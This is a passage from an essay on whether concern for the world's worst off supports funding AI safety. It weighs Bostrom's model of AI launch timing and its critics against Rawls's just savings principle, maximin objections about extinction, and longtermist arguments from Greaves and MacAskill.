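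A further comment describes a case in which only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would get the 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, so launching would raise the average only if the risk were below roughly one in 80,000. For everyone else, no risk would be worth taking. The case is extreme, but even protection as cheap as a bed net often fails to reach the poor now.

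Bostrom accepts that the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but he treats such questions as outside the scope of his paper. That is reasonable for a paper about timing, but it means his claim about the poor rests on an assumption he does not defend.

Other readers feared that powerful people would use AI to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's formula gives life after success a positive quality, so it cannot represent a future worse than death. The possibility of such a future would give a poor person reason to accept much less risk.

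One reader also noticed that the simple model treats two different gambles alike. In one, everybody faces a 97% chance of dying together. In the other, a random 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Each person has the same prospects either way. The reader found the second gamble horrible, and the first even worse because it would probably leave no later generations. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that people who care about equal outcomes, and not just equal chances, have a reason to object to the second gamble in particular. This is again the dispute between ex post and ex ante judgements. Bostrom's models of timing use expected utility throughout.

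Surgeons normally need a patient's consent, and Häggström points out that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but he does not require unanimity because that would amount to a ban. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000.

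Jan Kulveit, commenting on LessWrong, likewise said that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences, such as wanting their children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform it. He added that whoever decides about AI will probably not use the most legitimate process, so it helps to know which decision to push for. That is a reason to do the calculation, but it does not give anyone permission to act on it. A poor person may have reason to accept a 25% risk of death and still have a strong complaint against a company that imposes that risk without asking.

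### What follows for policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the launch date, and a pause might come too early, move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or become permanent. He prefers a short pause, late in the process, by a developer that is ahead of its rivals, because such a pause needs no new system of enforcement and ends when the rivals catch up.

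Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown its conclusions when someone objects. He worries that company leaders and politicians will take the argument literally. When Kulveit made a similar prediction on LessWrong, Bostrom said it was plausible.

Even if Bostrom's prioritarian argument is sound, it counts against delaying AI, not against making it safer. In his models, lowering the risk for any given launch date gives everyone more expected years, including the person with 30 years left. A donor who accepts the argument can therefore still fund safety research. The argument does give donors a reason to be wary of campaigns for a long pause, but that reason is much weaker if the gains from AI are unlikely to reach the poor.

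## Deciding whether people not yet born can be the worst off

Bostrom's timing models leave out everyone who does not exist yet, but extinction is the worst state of the world in large part because nobody would live after it. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) cites an estimate of 10¹⁴ future people if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years. That is more than 12,000 times the number alive today. A donor who applies outcome maximin to total years lived can add these people's years, which makes extinction far worse.

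The maximin equity criterion applies only if someone is worst off. The deaths of people now alive count under either rule. But if later people never live, it isn't obvious that extinction leaves any of them badly off.

### Why Rawls treats saving separately

Rawls treats what generations owe one another mainly as a question of how much each should set aside for machines, schools, knowledge and just institutions instead of consuming. In section 44 of *A Theory of Justice*, he argues that the difference principle cannot settle this question. Savings accumulate, so the earliest generation is usually the poorest, and saving makes it poorer still. Later generations cannot compensate it.

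Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, illustrates the problem with invented levels of income and wealth.

| Policy | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Every later generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saving until just institutions are secure | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The lowest level is 2 without saving and 1 with it. Maximin across generations therefore forbids saving, and everyone stays at 2 for ever. Rawls could not accept this, because a society that never saves may never be able to give its members effective liberties.

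Rawls instead proposes a just savings principle, a schedule that fixes what share of its output a society should save at each level of wealth. The share is low while people are poor and rises as they grow richer. Once just institutions are secure, a society only has to maintain them. To find a fair rate, the parties in the original position imagine themselves as fathers and balance what they would put aside for their sons against what they could claim from their own fathers. Rawls does not work out actual rates. He mainly wants to exclude extremes, including the utilitarian one, in which poor generations make heavy sacrifices because so many richer people will benefit later.

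The savings principle limits the difference principle. A society first sets aside its fair share for the future and then does as much as it can for its least advantaged members. *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (Attas, 2009) therefore treats just savings as a clause in the full statement of the difference principle.

The parties in the original position are contemporaries, although they don't know which generation they belong to. In section 24, Rawls refuses to treat the original position as a meeting of everyone who will or could ever live. He thinks this idea lacks a clear sense and would no longer be "a natural guide to intuition". He wants a viewpoint that anyone can take up at any time, just by setting aside certain information when they reason.

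Contemporaries who care only about their own interests would save nothing, because nothing they agree to can change whether their predecessors saved. In the first edition, Rawls dealt with this problem by assuming that the parties were heads of families who cared about their descendants.

### English's criticism and Rawls's revision

Jane English, a philosopher who had studied with Rawls, attacked this assumption in *Justice between generations* (1977). She argued that Rawls had not justified saving at all and that the result was, in a phrase Picchio quotes, "built into the premises". She also noted that economists who treat the household as an individual overlook part of what women contribute.

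*Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* (D'Alessandro 2022) describes two further objections. First, Rawls did not specify how much the heads of families care. They might be willing to starve to send their children to college, or willing only to drive a cheaper car. Second, some people have no children, and some children have no household to save for them, so family feeling cannot explain why people in general should save for later people in general.

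English's solution was to put people from different generations into the original position. Since any of them might turn out to live later, they would all want earlier people to save. So that the early poor would not have to save for the later rich, she placed the duty to save on the best-off members of each generation, once they had done what they could for the worst off of their own time. Suppose the poor are at 2 now, but their grandchildren will be at 1 unless the rich, who are at 6, give up one unit to maintain dams and schools. If this brings the grandchildren up to 2, it raises the lowest position across both periods, and today's poor lose nothing.

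English expected this rule to require only slow saving. Much of it would require little sacrifice, such as oiling machines and writing down what people have learned. Governments could also do the reverse and borrow, so that better-off people later help worse-off people now. English accepted that a society at subsistence level might never have a duty of justice to start the saving that leads to centuries of progress, though people might want that progress for reasons other than justice. Her version of the theory therefore gives little support to the idea that we owe it to the unborn to secure a long and splendid future.

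Rawls revised his account in two steps. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* keeps the family ties but adds that the parties must choose a principle they wish all earlier generations to have followed. The *Restatement* drops the family ties and relies on this condition alone. D'Alessandro writes that English's criticisms persuaded Rawls, but Rawls credits a suggestion that Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit made in 1972 and says that English stated it independently. Rawls did not adopt English's mixed assembly, and his parties remain contemporaries.

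Picchio points out that the revision doesn't help the first generation to save, which has no predecessors to benefit from. If the parties might belong to that generation, maximin still leads them to save nothing. He replies that Rawls's own conditions for using maximin fail here, because the first generation's loss is bearable and the possible gains are large. He suggests that the parties instead use maximax, choosing the act whose best possible outcome is best. He is right that the conditions fail, but he concedes that the parties would then choose a principle requiring continual economic growth, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

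Both versions concern what each generation passes on to the next, and both assume that there will be a next one. In the *Restatement*, Rawls writes that the idea of a political society one day winding up its affairs is "foreign to our conception of society". His theory therefore does not consider a generation that asks whether to be the last.

### Comparing whole histories

Rawls refused to apply the difference principle across time, but others have tried. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good efficiently, argues that distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. Rawls expected later generations to be richer, but the essay argues that AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change give us reason to think they may be much worse off.

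In this version, the parties choose between whole possible histories without knowing when they will live. Each period has a single level of welfare, and a level of 0 is neither better nor worse than not existing.

| History | Period A | Period B | Period C | Period D | Lowest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who adds up welfare prefers P. The parties choose Q, because nobody in it has a life worse than nothing.

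The rule gives priority to whoever is worst off, whether they are alive now or not yet born. Millions of children already die each year before they are five, so people in 2200 would have to fare very badly to be worse off than those children. A donor who expects a catastrophe to leave survivors in misery can use the rule to justify preventing it. But the rule gives strange results for extinction, because extinction leaves no survivors.

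### The objection that maximin favours extinction

Some future people will probably have lives worse than not existing. If humanity dies out, nobody will live those lives, so a principle concerned only with the worst off seems to favour extinction. Michael St Jules raised this problem in a comment on D'Alessandro's essay. The Forum essay sets out a case of this kind.

| History | Period A | Period B | Period C | Lowest | Total |
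|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | Nobody exists | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin selects R, the history that ends in extinction. The essay says S has the larger total, but on these numbers the totals are equal. Raising the last period of S to 2, or to 2,000, would make S's total larger, but maximin would still select R.

Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction depended on the probability of a long miserable future, whereas St Jules's argument requires only one sufficiently bad life, however many good ones accompany it. He allows for exceptions, since we might be able to rule out such lives in some other way. Dying out might also produce worse lives than any it prevented, as a slow and painful AI catastrophe might, and human survival might prevent worse lives among animals or other beings.

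The objection needs adjusting if the rule covers everyone who ever lives, because it then covers the dead, and history already contains lives of almost unrelieved pain. Unless some future life is worse than all of these, the minimum is the same whether humanity continues or not, and strict maximin ranks the two equally. St Jules explains his view by saying that extinction would leave fewer people near the bottom. This is closer to leximin, which would break the tie in favour of extinction if a future life would be the second worst.

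One reply in the same discussion is that the difference principle applies to laws and social systems, not to every act. On this reading, it forbids only social and political systems that predictably produce unjust inequalities. If it forbade every act that helps to bring about such an inequality, including having a child who turns out to be badly off, almost everything people do would be wrong.

Rawls himself holds the narrower reading, which avoids the objection. He compares ways of organising a society that continues, and he counts the family as part of the basic structure because it reproduces society from one generation to the next. But on this reading the difference principle condemns neither the births that follow from survival nor their absence, so it gives a donor no reason to prevent extinction. The maximin equity criterion is not restricted to institutions, so the objection still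 applies to it.

*Moderate scarcity.* The Forum essay offers a different reply. Rawls's principles are for societies under moderate scarcity, where cooperation is worthwhile because resources are neither unlimited nor hopelessly short. The essay takes this to mean that there is enough for everybody's basic needs but not for everything everybody wants. It argues that people who never exist and people with lives worse than nothing do not have their basic needs met, so both R and S are excluded and the parties would never face the choice.

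This reply is mistaken because moderate scarcity depends on what resources allow, not on what happens to people. A society can have enough food for everyone and still let some people starve. Moderate scarcity holds in that society, and Rawls's principles should condemn the starvation as unjust. On the most promising version of the essay's own definition, a world is moderately scarce if, from some moment on, there is a physically possible future in which everyone's needs are eventually met, though never all their wants. S can meet this definition even though the people in period B fare terribly, because things could have gone better for them.

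R could also pass, if humanity could have survived. Excluding it would require claiming that people who never exist have unmet needs. If the reply did succeed, the principle would not apply to a choice between extinction and survival, so nobody could use it to argue for AI safety. The objection therefore stands against any rule that takes the minimum over everyone who ever lives.

### Why never existing is hard to count as a low position

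A donor could try to turn the objection around by treating people who never exist as the worst off, because they get no years, no income and no liberties. It would then seem natural to score them at 0 and say that extinction leaves trillions of people at the bottom.

Suppose two people will live to 60 and 80, and a third, if born, would live a good life to 50. If the rule ignores people who never exist, the minimum is 60 without the third person and 50 with them. Having the child counts as a change for the worse, even though the child would enjoy life and nobody else would lose anything. More generally, adding people to a population can lower its minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it unless existing people also benefit. Extinction therefore counts as bad under this version of the rule only because of its effects on people who exist.

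If the third person scores 0 when never born, so does every other possible person who is never born. Having the child would seem much better if we counted only these three people, because the minimum would rise from 0 to 50. But there is no end to the number of possible people, so some are never born however many are. The minimum is therefore 0 in every history where all lives are worth living, including one in which humanity dies out tomorrow, and below 0 in any history that contains a life worse than nothing. By this measure, extinction is always at least as good as survival.

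Counting only the people who would exist if humanity survived would not break the donor's tie. Different policies lead to different births, because they change who meets whom and when they have children. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem. Each policy would leave at 0 the people whom another policy would have brought into existence.

A score of 0 is also doubtful for someone who is never conceived. A baby who dies within an hour has had a very short life, and we can say that it went badly. The two cases look alike in arithmetic, but without conception there is no life that could be short or go badly. Rawls's measure fits such people even less well, since he compares social positions, and a position needs someone to occupy it.

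D'Alessandro suggests admitting possible people to the original position and assuming that they would prefer a sufficiently good life to never existing. They would then agree to make the future population as large as the difference principle allows. This would give contractualists a reason to care about extinction, but it brings back the assembly of possible people that Rawls rejected. It is also unclear how the difference principle should treat never existing. If never existing counts as a position below every decent life, it is the worst position in every society. If it doesn't count as a position, the principle ignores it, and the theory has to include the wish to exist as a separate aim.

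### What a generation would want from its predecessors

Porter and Gibbons use Rawls's theory, but not the difference principle, to give a reason to prevent extinction. They take his revised condition about earlier generations, which he applied to saving, and extend it to danger. They define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and exercise two moral powers: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. Both extinction and permanent oppression would qualify.

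Porter and Gibbons also draw on a remark in which Rawls accepts that a principle of meeting citizens' basic needs comes before equal liberty, at least as far as citizens must have those needs met to understand and use their rights. They conclude that the parties would be greatly concerned to prevent a catastrophe, since it would take away these necessities and citizens' lives. They stress that this argument is not utilitarian, because the parties want to protect each citizen's fundamental interests rather than increase total well-being.

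The argument works well for people who will exist and inherit a danger. Suppose one generation builds an unsafe AI system and leaves it running, and it kills everyone 80 years later. The victims could reasonably complain that their predecessors were careless. But if the system kills its builders before they have any successors, no later generation exists to make this complaint. A party in the original position knows that its own generation exists, so it knows that no earlier catastrophe prevented that generation from existing.

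Porter and Gibbons anticipate the objection that the parties have no reason to care about merely possible people. They answer that duties to the future follow from the idea of society as a fair scheme of cooperation over time, and do not depend on identifying particular individuals. In their view, handing each generation a greater risk than the last goes against the spirit of that scheme. They add that the parties would care about the danger even if they set the future aside, because it also threatens the generation they represent.

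Both answers are plausible, but neither makes the unborn a worst-off group. The first relies on a commitment to keeping a just society going, which a person can hold without thinking that anyone suffers by never being born. The second is about the deaths of people alive at the time.

Still, if reducing existential risk is part of what each generation owes the next, it could have the same priority as just savings, which take precedence over the difference principle. A just society would then pay its share of prevention before maximizing the income of its poorest members. But Rawls limits this kind of duty to each generation's fair share. That share is smaller for poorer societies, so it would be odd to fund AI safety by taking money from the very poor.

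Outcome maximin has no such limit. It would require a society to accept any loss needed to be certain of avoiding extinction, unless the result would be equally bad. The savings argument can therefore support some of the same spending, but it doesn't make the two readings of maximin agree, because it adds a duty to the future alongside the concern for the worst off.

### Priority to the worse off and very large numbers

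Wall, in *Just savings and the difference principle*, argues that Rawls's savings principle fits badly with the difference principle and makes more sense as a form of prioritarianism. A prioritarian can ask a poor early generation to give up a little if richer later generations would gain a great deal. Picchio objects that Rawls based the difference principle on reciprocity, not on priority for the badly off. Picchio is right about Rawls, but later generations cannot reciprocate, so Wall's suggestion is worth considering even if Rawls would not have accepted it.

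Greaves and MacAskill think that this kind of priority is compatible with concern for the future. They defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Their main argument relies on adding up expected well-being, but they write that it also works, with only minor changes, for a prioritarian who judges ex post.

At the illustrative price used earlier, $5,000 cuts the chance of extinction by 5 in a billion. With 10¹⁴ future people at stake, that adds 500,000 lives on average, while $5,000 spent on malaria nets saves about one. A prioritarian would prefer the nets only if they gave the child with malaria about 500,000 times as much weight as an average future person.

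The result depends on the estimates. Greaves and MacAskill describe a combination that would reverse it, with the same 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and $1 billion removing only 0.001% of that chance. Every $100 would then save 0.001 lives, compared with 0.025 if spent on nets, at their figure of about $4,000 a life. They consider this combination unreasonable. Its figure for the risk is far below most current estimates. It is harder to know how much of the risk the money would remove, and a donor could be much more pessimistic about that than they are.

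This calculation also assumes that creating a good life is a benefit comparable to saving one. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that this is false on many views. On a person-affecting view, premature extinction is at worst neutral with respect to the unborn, because they never exist to be made worse off. A prioritarian who agrees would count only the people whom extinction kills and leave the 500,000 extra lives out of the comparison.

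Even a prioritarian who counts those lives is not applying the maximin equity criterion, which ranks the smallest gain to the worst-off person above 10¹⁴ good lives. The argument can therefore persuade a donor who cares especially about the poor to fund AI safety, but it requires dropping the absolute priority that defines the equity reading.

Greaves and MacAskill argue differently about AI risks that would leave many people alive. An advanced AI system might lock in a bad form of society for a very long time. A large population would exist either way, and safety work would affect how well people live. Most person-affecting views allow this to count as an improvement, but the narrowest do not, because they rule out comparisons between histories containing different people.

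A donor who compares the worst-off class in each possible future can also recognise that people not yet born may be the worst off. If a badly designed AI system would leave the poorest tenth in 2200 worse off than the poorest tenth today, preventing that outcome raises the lowest position across the whole period. The donor would want to fund research on who controls powerful AI systems and how people could correct the systems' mistakes, even if that research did nothing to make extinction less likely.
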